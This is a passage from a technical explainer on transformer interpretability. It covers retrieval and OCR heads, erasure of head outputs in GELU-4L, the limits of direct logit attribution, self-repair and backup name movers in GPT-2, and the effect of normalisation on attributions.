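In Gemma-3-27B, the corrected scores were still highest in layers 35 to 60, so the concentration of retrieval heads there does not seem to be an artefact of ignoring later layers. Two heads in layer 11 also joined the top group, so the uncorrected score may have missed some early retrieval heads.

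The correction explained only part of the reversal in this model. The corrected ranking closed much of the gap with the attention-only control when the researchers ablated many heads. When they ablated only a few, the original LOCOS ranking identified heads whose removal did more damage than those picked by either alternative. Gema and colleagues conclude that, in this model, where a head attends is more informative about its effect than any linear measure they tried of what it writes.

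### Is any single head important?

Activation patching measures a head's effect through all later layers, including the MLPs. Gema and colleagues ran a model once with the needle intact and once with it removed or scrambled. They inserted one head's output from the intact run into the damaged run and measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer relative to its strongest competitor. This takes an extra run for every head and prompt, so they did it for only two models.

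Patching and LOCOS both favoured late layers, but their top tens shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Two random sets of ten heads from Qwen3-8B would share about 0.1 on average, so the overlap isn't accidental. But because the overlap is small, Gema and colleagues say that the LOCOS heads matter as a group, and that a high score does not show that the model depends on any one of them.

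In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS gave high scores to several heads in the first layer, but patching did not. The researchers suggest that later layers may cancel what these heads write, or that other heads may do the same job, so that no single head matters. The second explanation would fit better if the experiment had removed a head from a working model, but it instead patched the head's output into a run that lacked the needle, where other heads had nothing to retrieve.

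The high scores are also surprising because heads in the first layer read only token embeddings, so the vector at "Tower" can't yet contain anything about Yuki. A first-layer head could copy the name from the position where it appears, but it couldn't do the non-literal retrieval that LOCOS is meant to find.

A single ranking also averages over many output tokens, but different heads may matter for different tokens. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the criterion of Wu and colleagues separately to each token as the model generated it. In Qwen3-8B, about 20 heads met the criterion at a time, but 415 of the model's 1,152 heads met it at least once.

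In Llama-3.1-8B, masking 20 of the heads that met the criterion for the current token reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. Masking a similar number of heads from a fixed ranking reduced it far less. With the current token's heads masked, several top heads from the fixed ranking began to meet the criterion, but they did not make up for the loss. The comparison has its own circularity, because the researchers chose the heads for each token after seeing which token the model would produce. It still suggests that a head with a low average score can matter for a particular token.

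### Turning image activations into words

Using the actual vectors also lets researchers apply OV matrices to inputs that have no column in the table. Vision-language models divide an image into patches and give each one a vector, called an image token, that doesn't correspond to any word in the vocabulary. In September 2026, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues showed in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* that the heads these models use to read printed words can also put other parts of an image into words.

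To find the heads, they placed random English words on photographs and asked four models to transcribe them. They applied the unembedding to each head's output and ranked the heads by the average probability this gave to the correct word. Ablating the top 10% of heads left the models unable to read the words, while ablating the same number of random late heads did less damage.

When the researchers forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model answered "feathers", and when they redirected the heads to a branch, it answered "branch". The heads can therefore steer the model's answer, but the model may not depend on them for other visual questions. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, ablating them did not affect yes-or-no or numerical answers, and it affected other answers only slightly more than ablating random heads did.

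Redirecting attention takes a separate run for each image token. Feucht and colleagues get a similar result by adding up the OV matrices of all the selected heads:

L = sum of W_OV over the selected heads

They multiply an image token's vector by L, then apply the final normalisation and the unembedding. The result shows approximately which words these heads would promote if they all attended fully to that token. The researchers call this a verbalization lens. It has the same form as an OV table, with image activations in place of token embeddings. It also applies late heads to vectors from much earlier layers, which never happens when the model runs normally.

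Even at layer 0 of the language model, the lens gave sensible words, such as "cloud" for a patch of cloud, while the plain logit lens produced mostly noise. In every layer, it also distinguished images with a given object from images without it almost perfectly.

Locating the object was harder. The researchers compared the area the lens picked out with the object's true area, dividing their overlap by the total area the two covered. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this ratio averaged 0.190 for the new lens, 0.161 for the logit lens and 0.167 for a lens made from random heads. One possible reason for the difficulty is that the model stores general information about an image in unrelated patches.

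Readable words don't prove that the model uses the information, so Feucht and colleagues also ran the method in reverse on the two Qwen3-VL models. They used an approximate inverse of L to find the directions in the image vectors that the heads would turn into the words "ant" and "iPod". They then removed the "ant" direction from the image tokens and added the "iPod" direction. Qwen3-VL-2B described a photograph of an ant as an iPod resting on a plant stem, with a glossy, reddish-brown finish that apparently came from the ant.

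In tests on 256 images, these edits worked better than edits made directly with the words' unembedding vectors. They worked best when the researchers added the new concept at a greater strength than the old one had. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the image tokens may still contain information about the original object outside the direction they removed.

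## A four-layer model: direct effects cancelled by later heads

Direct logit attribution (DLA) credits a head with the whole vector it adds to the residual stream, even if a later component removes that vector before it reaches the unembedding. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that later heads remove almost all of one head's output. On some prompts, DLA still makes this head appear to help the model choose the right word.

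DLA assumes that whatever a component writes to the residual stream stays there until the end. But in 2021, Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components do "memory management", clearing out what earlier components wrote to free space for others. Their reason was that a model's heads and neurons produce many more numbers than the residual stream can hold separately, so space in the stream should be in high demand.

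Janiak and colleagues call this erasure and define it in three steps:

1. A component writes a vector to the residual stream.
2. Later components read the vector and use it.
3. An erasing component reads the vector and writes its negative, which removes it from the stream.

They looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a small GPT-2-style model that Neel Nanda trained on web text and Python code. Each of its four layers has eight attention heads followed by an MLP. The residual stream has 512 dimensions, and each head can write to 64 dimensions, which adds up to 2,048 for the 32 heads alone.

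### Following one head's output

To measure how much of a vector b is present in another vector a, the researchers use the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / (squared length of b)

Suppose a head writes b = (2, 0), and the residual stream is then a = (2, 5). The ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the head's output is fully present. If a later head adds (−1.8, 1), whose ratio is −3.6/4 = −0.9, the stream becomes (0.2, 6) and its ratio falls to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Ratios for the same b add, so a researcher can calculate how much each later head contributed to a fall.

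Janiak and colleagues computed the ratio for every component's output at each later point in the model, using 300 random samples of the training data. The clearest case was L0H2, which is head 2 in layer 0, counting both from zero:

| Point in the model | Median share of L0H2's output in the stream |
|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | about 0 |
| After the heads in layer 0 | about 1 |
| After layer 1 | about 1 |
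| After the heads in layer 2 | 0.12 |

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output. Together they cancelled a median of 90.7% of it. In a quarter of cases they wrote at least 1.128 times as much as L0H2 had, more than cancelling its output.

### Testing whether the removal depends on L0H2

A negative ratio does not prove that the layer-2 heads read L0H2's output, because they might write the same vector without it, and that vector might happen to point the opposite way. To test this, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that these heads use to compute their values. This blocks V-composition between L0H2 and the layer-2 heads without changing where the heads attend.

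With L0H2's output hidden, the median ratio after the layer-2 heads stayed at 0.91 instead of falling to 0.12, and the individual heads' ratios went from clearly negative to near zero. Janiak and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on reading L0H2's output through the value weights. The ratio still fell after layer 2 in the altered run, so later components seem to remove some of what the layer-2 heads leave.

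The experiment supports the first and third steps of the definition. It does not show which components use L0H2's output before layer 2, or whether any component uses the cleared space afterwards. The later heads clearly erase L0H2's output, but the idea that they do so to free up space is still a conjecture.

### What erasure does to the attributions

The unembedding is linear, so a vector and its negative have opposite effects on every logit. If L0H2's output favours one token over another, the component of the layer-2 heads' output that points in the opposite direction should favour the second token over the first.

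Janiak and colleagues checked this on 30 samples of training text. At every position, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and computed L0H2's contribution to the logit difference between them. They did the same for the erasing heads, counting only the part of their output that disappears when L0H2's output is removed from the input to their values. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

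The correlation was much weaker, about −0.16, when measured with the erasing heads' entire output instead of just that part, probably because these heads also do other things. Someone who compared the heads' ordinary attributions could easily miss the cancellation.

The 61% is lower than the 90.7% that the heads removed by projection ratio, but the two figures measure different things. The projection ratio counts everything the heads write along L0H2's output, including the part that does not depend on L0H2. It also covers the whole output, whereas a logit difference depends only on the part along one direction, where the cancellation may be less exact.

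Erasure can also make the erasing heads look like negative heads, such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. If L0H2 raises the correct token's logit, the layer-2 heads have negative attributions for that token. But head 10.7 attends to a token because the model is about to predict it, while the layer-2 heads remove L0H2's output whether or not it raises the correct token's logit.

### Four misleading prompts

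The researchers next looked for prompts on which a large attribution for L0H2 would be easy to misread. They found four tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently align with its output, then wrote a prompt for each that made the token the model's top prediction:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | bottom | top | 1.07 |
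| I went to university at Michigan | State | University | 1.89 |
| The start of a method definition in a Python class | __ | get | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | Church | church | 0.94 |

According to DLA, L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" in the first prompt. This attribution hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input 300 times with unrelated text of the same length, so it does not depend on the head detecting the phrase "either on the top" and promoting the opposite. They found the same for the other three prompts. When they ran the test on the head with the highest attribution for each prompt, those attributions changed a great deal.

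L0H2's output therefore depends very little on the words in the text. It may depend on position instead, because GELU-4L adds a vector for each position to the token embeddings, and the replacement texts had the same number of tokens.

The paper concludes that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these four predictions, but this wording combines its direct and indirect effects. L0H2 does contribute directly, since its output is one of the vectors in the final sum and favours "bottom". If we deleted that vector from the sum and kept all the others, the logit difference would fall by exactly its DLA value. But the layer-2 heads would write something different if L0H2 had written nothing. Suppose L0H2's attribution, which is its direct effect, is +0.50. With the average slope of −0.613, the erasing heads would contribute about −0.31 because of it, which is part of the indirect effect. The net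 effect would be about +0.19 before any response from later layers.

Replacing L0H2's input shows that the head does not use the prompt to choose "bottom", but it does not show that later heads cancel the head's effect. The attribution would also stay the same on unrelated text if the head always added the same amount to "bottom" and nothing removed it. The earlier experiments show that later heads generally remove what L0H2 writes, but the study did not measure the net effect on these four prompts.

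### Finding the cancellation in the OV circuits

The erasing heads' OV matrices could show the cancellation in advance. Let b_j be the vector that L0H2 wrote at position j, and let a^e_ij be the weight with which erasing head e attends from i to j. Leaving normalisation aside, the part of the erasing heads' output at position i that comes from L0H2 is

Σ_e Σ_j a^e_ij W^e_OV b_j

For complete erasure, this sum has to equal −b_i. One head could achieve this alone by attending only to the current position, if its OV matrix turned b_i into −b_i, which would make b_i an eigenvector of the matrix with eigenvalue −1. Several heads could also each remove a fraction of b_i. They could attend to other positions too, provided that L0H2 had written nearly the same vector there. This is plausible in GELU-4L because L0H2's output depends little on the text.

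Multiplying the sum by the unembedding gives the logit changes that the erasing heads make because of L0H2. A researcher can compare these with W_U b_i, the changes that L0H2 makes directly. If the two lists are nearly opposite, the head's direct attributions reveal little about its net effect.

The ordinary end-to-end OV circuit of an erasing head would probably not show the erasure, because it has columns only for token embeddings. We would need to add a column for L0H2's typical output. The table for a virtual head, made by multiplying the two heads' OV matrices, would cover only the part of that output that comes from token embeddings. If most of the output comes from the position vectors, this table would also miss most of the erasure.

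*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates transformers into readable programs, applies the same principle. When an MLP layer affects the prediction mainly through a later head, the method multiplies the MLP's output by that head's OV matrix before applying the unembedding. The paper argues that skipping this step captures only a side effect of the component and can lead to a plausible but illusory interpretation.

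### Remedies and limits

Janiak and colleagues recommend testing attributions on varied prompts, especially ones with different correct answers. Suppose L0H2 always adds 0.5 to the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". Its contribution to the correct answer is +0.5 on prompts that should end in "bottom" and −0.5 on prompts that should end in "top", so the average over equal numbers of both is zero. Averaging removes a constant preference like this, but it would not remove the misleading attributions of a head whose output depends on the prompt and is later erased.

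For that reason they also recommend activation patching. It includes the effect of later layers' responses to the replaced output, so a contribution that later heads cancel no longer looks large. But the replacement has to differ from the original output. Patching L0H2 with its output on unrelated text of the same length would change little, because the two outputs are similar. Removing the output entirely is a stronger test, though other components may then compensate.

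The study covers one head in one small model, and the researchers say further work is needed to find out how far the result generalises. They chose the four tokens because L0H2's output aligns with them. The prompts show that DLA can mislead, but not how often it does.

### Erasure in larger models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full demonstration in a larger model, which would mean tracing one head's output and showing that particular later heads read and remove it. Most of the new evidence concerns whole layers or MLPs rather than individual heads.

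Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output in Llama 3.1 70B with the residual stream it was added to. After the first few layers, the output of most layers in the first half of the model pointed partly opposite to the stream. This changed abruptly around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already there. The researchers interpret the first pattern as erasing features, but they caution that the comparison is less informative if features share directions. The comparison also doesn't show which earlier component's output a layer is removing.

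In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the output of the layer just before it. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2. When the researchers scaled one layer's output up or down in the next layer's input, the opposition grew or shrank roughly in proportion, so the next layer's output depends on what it opposes. Most of the opposition came from the MLPs. The outputs of different attention layers were positively correlated on average, although a few heads could still be erasing earlier outputs.

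Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. They did not test this, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found a simpler explanation in *Closed Gates Leak*. They removed the previous layer's output from the next MLP's input, much as Janiak and colleagues had kept L0H2's output out of the later heads' values. In all ten models they tested with gated MLPs, the MLP wrote against the previous layer's output. But it wrote at least as strongly against the same layer's output from a different token, so the opposition was not specific to what the previous layer had just written.

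The MLPs' gating causes this. Each neuron multiplies a linear reading of the residual stream by a gate, which is closed when the neuron is inactive. With the usual activation functions, a closed gate is slightly negative rather than zero, so a neuron that strengthens a direction when its gate is open subtracts a little of that direction when its gate is closed. Between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at any one token, and together they shrink most of what the MLP reads.

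Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of the gate. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021. After the same training with the gate unchanged, it was −0.170.

This leak may also reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. They found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they detect, while later ones tend more towards removing it. Csordás and colleagues seem to have observed the reverse. But if most of the strengthening neurons have closed gates at a given token, the early layers can still weaken what they read.

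General shrinkage would affect DLA most for early heads, since more layers follow them. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the next gated MLP shrinks an average direction by 15 to 46%. If ten layers each removed 15% of a head's remaining output and nothing restored it, about a fifth would be left. This estimate is rough because directions vary widely, and a fifth to a third of them grow.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to the write, use and erase sequence. In several Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks write enormous values to a few coordinates of the residual stream. The values persist through most of the model until one or a few late blocks cancel them by writing their negatives. In between, they help create attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The values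 occur at only a few tokens and are written mostly by feed-forward (MLP) blocks. DLA could assign very large, opposite contributions to the blocks that write and remove them.

Some heads also oppose one another without erasure. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models labelled examples of a rule and a new case to label. One group of heads, the writers, supported the correct label, and another, the cancellers, opposed it. In one setting with the 410-million-parameter model, removing both groups changed almost nothing.

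The effects of removing each group separately show why this isn't erasure. Suppose that a writer adds 1.0 to the logit difference and an eraser subtracts 0.9, but only because it reads the writer's output:

| Heads removed | Expected change with erasure | Change in Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Cancellers or erasers | +0.9 | +0.29 |
| Both | −0.1 | 0.00 |

With erasure, the eraser writes only in response to the writer's output, so removing the writer also silences the eraser and the total barely changes. In Pythia-410M, removing the writers had nearly as large an effect as removing the cancellers, and the two effects almost added up to the effect of removing both. The cancellers must therefore have kept writing against the correct label even without the writers' output.

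## Removing a head: how later components and normalisation compensate

In GELU-4L, deleting L0H2's output would also remove most of what the erasing heads write to cancel it, so the logits would change less than the head's direct effect suggests. Researchers have found similar gaps in many models and call the compensation self-repair. Later heads and neurons cause some of it, but the simplest cause is the final normalisation, which direct logit attribution (DLA) holds fixed.

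### Normalisation rescales what is left

Suppose the final normalisation just divides the residual stream by its length. A head writes (3, 0), everything else adds up to (0, 4), and a token's unembedding row is (1, 1). The final vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the token's logit is 7/5 = 1.4. DLA keeps the divisor at 5, so it attributes a logit contribution of 3/5 = 0.6 to the head.

Removing the head leaves (0, 4), which has length 4, so the logit becomes 4/4 = 1.0. It has dropped by only 0.4:

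| | Head's contribution | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head present, divisor 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Head removed, divisor held at 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Head removed, divisor recomputed as 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The smaller divisor increases the contribution of the rest of the model from 0.8 to 1.0. In general, if removing a head changes the divisor from S to S′, the logit regains (S/S′ − 1) times the rest of the model's original contribution. Here, that is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

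The amount regained depends on the rest of the model, so it can exceed the head's own contribution. If the token's unembedding row were (1, 4), the head would still contribute 0.6, but everything else would contribute 3.2. Removing the head would then raise the logit from 3.8 to 4.0.

Rescaling also multiplies every logit by the same factor, so its effect on the gap between two tokens depends on how much of that gap the other components supply. For a rival token whose row is (0, 1), removing the head and rescaling raises the logit from 0.8 to 1.0 and reduces the gap between the original token and the rival from 0.6 to 0. This drop equals the head's direct effect on the gap. Normalisation does not compensate for any of it because the other components contribute equally to both tokens' logits.

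### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much of a head's direct effect a model makes up for. Earlier work had found self-repair in narrower cases. Wang and colleagues found it on the name task, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it when they ablated whole attention layers on factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on text from The Pile, a large and varied training dataset, using models including several from the Pythia family, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B.

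They mostly used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text. For each token they recorded the change in the correct next token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect, with the normalisation factor fixed at its original value. They then calculated

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, and its replacement output contributes nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, because later components have lowered the logit further. Rushing and Nanda call negative self-repair downstream breakage.

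A head tends to have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so self-repair was averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family. The repair was usually partial, so the correct token's logit still fell a little.

Self-repair varies widely around these averages. For a single head in Pythia-410M, the model made up for nearly all of the direct effect on some tokens and almost none of it on others. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose. For some heads, including head 14 in layer 20, the direct effect was often large but did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit when the head was removed. A researcher who ranked tokens by that head's direct effect would therefore learn little about where the model depends on it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair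 probably has no single clear explanation.

### How much of the repair is normalisation

Some heads in the last layer also showed self-repair. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer read the same input and work in parallel. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer's heads, so the repair must come from the normalisation's rescaling.

To see how often the divisor shrinks, Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M and again looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest:

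| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which the divisor shrank |
|---|---|
| Output on unrelated text | 90.66% |
| Average output | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

They suggest that components which favour the same token write in similar directions, so removing one of them makes their sum shorter. Choosing tokens where the head strongly favours the correct answer probably exaggerates this effect. If the normalisation divisor shrinks by just 2%, a gap of 10 between two logits grows by about 0.2, which matters because a direct effect above 1 is already large for many of these models. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation often raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive, as in the example with the row (1, 4).

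Rushing and Nanda estimated normalisation's contribution for earlier heads by subtracting the summed changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair. The remainder averaged about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect across many layers. This figure is rough because the raw ratios were often too extreme to average, so they counted values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. They treat the result as evidence that the effect is real and not small, rather than as a measurement. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair.

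### Neurons that stop erasing

Later MLP layers account for another part of the repair. If a neuron lowers a logit in response to a head's output, removing the head also removes that reduction. The neuron then seems to compensate for the ablation, though it has only stopped counteracting the head. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It is the same erasure seen in GELU-4L, observed when the head is removed.

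They looked for such neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M while ablating a head just before it. For each token, they picked the neuron that contributed most to the repair. That neuron usually had a negative direct effect on the correct token in the normal run and a less negative one after the ablation, even though the MLP layer as a whole nearly always favoured the correct token.

A few neurons often produced much of the compensation. When the researchers ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. But different neurons compensated on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens, so an analyst has no fixed set of compensating neurons to switch off.

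These few neurons also don't fully explain the repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the layer's neurons changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. The top neurons' contributions can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair.

### When the name movers are gone

The best-studied case of self-repair is the name task in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. They repeated their path patching on the ablated model and found other heads that now wrote the correct name directly to the logits. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers.

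In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one attends more to the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

*Copy Suppression* measures how much each head after the name movers contributes to the repair. It takes the change in the head's direct contribution to the logit difference when the name movers are ablated, and divides it by the total change. The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39%. These heads suppress whichever name the model is about to predict, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which had no large negative contribution to reduce and instead began to favour the correct name.

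The two kinds of head respond in opposite ways to what the name movers write:

| | Attention to a name that the name movers are copying | Effect of attending to a name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | increases | lowers its logit |
| Backup heads | decreases | raises its logit |

Removing the name movers therefore raises the correct name's logit through both. The researchers found the attention half of this pattern in the weights by multiplying each name mover's OV matrix by the later head's QK matrix, with effective embeddings on both sides, much as Elhage and colleagues had done for induction heads.

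Most backup heads don't seem to rely mainly on whether the residual stream already favours "Mary". The researchers split the change in the name movers' output into the part along Mary's unembedding vector and the part perpendicular to it, and fed each part separately into the queries of later heads. They also ablated head 10.7 and held the normalisation factor fixed. Removing the part along the unembedding vector made little difference to how most backup heads responded. Something in the perpendicular part, which has no effect on Mary's logit, seems to signal to these heads that the name movers have worked.

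DLA on that logit would show the name movers writing "Mary" and the backup heads taking over, but would miss the signal that links them. Even head 10.7 depends partly on the part of the name movers' output that is perpendicular to the unembedding vector. In a breakdown of the head's preference for attending to the correct name, this part mattered slightly more than the part along the vector.

### Finding backups before they are needed

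A backup head is hard to find in an intact model because it may have almost no effect there. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measurements of single components in an intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Two heads can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects, and both can have almost no influence on the output, but only one takes over when another head is removed.

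To find backup heads, one can ablate every candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In one set of tests, removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

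Each ranking's score is the chance that it puts a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so a ranking with no information would score 0.5. The new method scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Comparing each head's direct effect on the two names before and after the ablation scored 0.971, but it requires knowing which two names to compare. Reading logits therefore works well for detecting the backup heads' response once the right heads have been removed.

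The method works only if the name movers are removed first. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal changed the model's outputs about as much as removing the name movers. After removing those sets, the score fell to 0.40 on average. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. The researchers also removed the name movers while freezing the heads selected by the method at their original outputs. The model then did much worse on the task, which confirms that the change in these heads produces much of the compensation.

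### Why a model would have backups

It is not obvious why a model would learn to compensate for a missing head, since nobody removes heads during training. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause is dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training and so rewards redundancy. But dropout can't be the general explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without it.

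Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Each layer may correct the remaining errors in a draft prediction carried by the residual stream. Several heads could then be able to copy a name, and the first to do so would also signal that the name has been copied. If that head is removed, the signal never appears and a later head copies the name instead.

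Two observations fit this account. On general text, backup heads sometimes copy names even when nothing has been ablated. On the name task, they also start copying when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which doesn't yet contain the name movers' output. However, Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, and they present the hypothesis as speculative.

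Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components always respond to the affected signal in proportion to its strength, and that ablation reveals this response rather than switching it on. A single ablation can't test this claim because it shows a component's behaviour at only two strengths of the signal.

They therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal value, λ = 0 is halfway, and λ = −1 is the value for the opposite statement. A later component's contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

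contribution = b + γλ

A component with negative γ opposes the signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 52 had a reliably negative slope, 16 a reliably positive one, and 13 neither. These components were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for components in general. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

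The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence against backups. A head that attends to "Mary" slightly more each time the name movers write slightly less would also follow a straight line, even though it is acting as a backup. The lines also describe averages over many prompts, so they don't contradict the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda saw.

In the cases they checked, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the repair to normalisation. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 30%, because it is a share of the repair rather than of the direct effect. They also changed one or two neurons, which may barely affect the length of the residual stream.

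In an experiment in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, researchers removed ten answer-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As they removed more heads, the backup response increased and copy suppression fell almost to zero. When they instead removed these heads' contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads, the backup heads no longer compensated. The trigger for the backup heads must therefore depend partly on other components that also respond to the loss, which would make it even harder to find from one head's output.

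### Redistribution inside the softmax

Compensation can also happen within a single head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that both hold "Mary", and its OV column for "Mary" raises that name's logit by 4, so each position contributes 2. If a researcher blocks attention to one position, the softmax moves that position's share to the other and the head still adds 4, so testing the positions one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

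Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. It also misleads methods that use gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change instead of removing anything. Let s_j be the attention weight on position j, and let g_j be how much the output logit rises per unit of that weight. The effect of slightly raising the attention score for position j, before the softmax, is

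s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

where k runs over the other positions. In the example, both positions have g = 4, so the difference between them is zero. Every other position has a weight near zero, so the whole expression nearly vanishes although each weight matters a great deal.

The researchers looked for such cases among the most influential 1% of attention weights, requiring that all positions with a weight above 0.01 have similar values of g. Every input contained such cases, on average between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the cut-offs, which the researchers chose only to get examples to plot. In those examples, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

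Ablating the head's whole output avoids this problem, since no attention is left to redistribute. The problem arises when a researcher traces why the head attended to a particular token. An earlier head that helps mark one "Mary" as the answer might seem unimportant only because the later head can attend to the other "Mary" instead.

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), flattens the softmax when it computes gradients, so that more positions contribute and their differences no longer cancel. It also holds normalisation factors fixed and corrects the double counting that occurs when two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. On a benchmark for finding the parts of a model that perform a task, GIM had the highest average score on every task among the methods tested. In a related test that left out one correction at a time, omitting the softmax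 correction usually made the smallest difference. Attention self-repair is common, but in these tests ignoring it usually did less harm than ignoring normalisation.

### GPT-2 without normalisation

If the final rescaling makes direct effects hard to interpret, one option is to remove it from the model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. LayerNorm, GPT-2's form of normalisation, divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. They replaced this standard deviation with a constant, its average over many tokens. Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the models, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement, for 300 to 800 training steps in total.

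The cost in accuracy was small. For comparison, they gave another copy of each model the same amount of extra training with normalisation left in. The losses on a filtered version of The Pile were:

| Model | Original | Extra training, with normalisation | Extra training, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
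| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The filter excluded texts with tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, the data used for the extra training. On the unfiltered version, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without normalisation rose to 130 because its predictions were confidently wrong on a handful of texts.

Baroni and colleagues then checked DLA on every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. They subtracted a head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation, and measured the change in the correct token's logit. They call this change the direct effect, whereas Rushing and Nanda use the term for the value with the divisor held fixed. For the example head that writes (3, 0), the direct effect is 0.6 by Rushing and Nanda's definition and 0.4 by Baroni and colleagues'. DLA gives 0.6, which is 50% too high by Baroni and colleagues' definition.

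In the original GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average direct effect, and in the copy with extra training it was 58%. In the model without normalisation it was necessarily zero, because the two calculations are the same when the divisor is constant. These percentages may overstate the problem for predictions, since a single logit can include shifts shared by all tokens, which don't change the softmax output.

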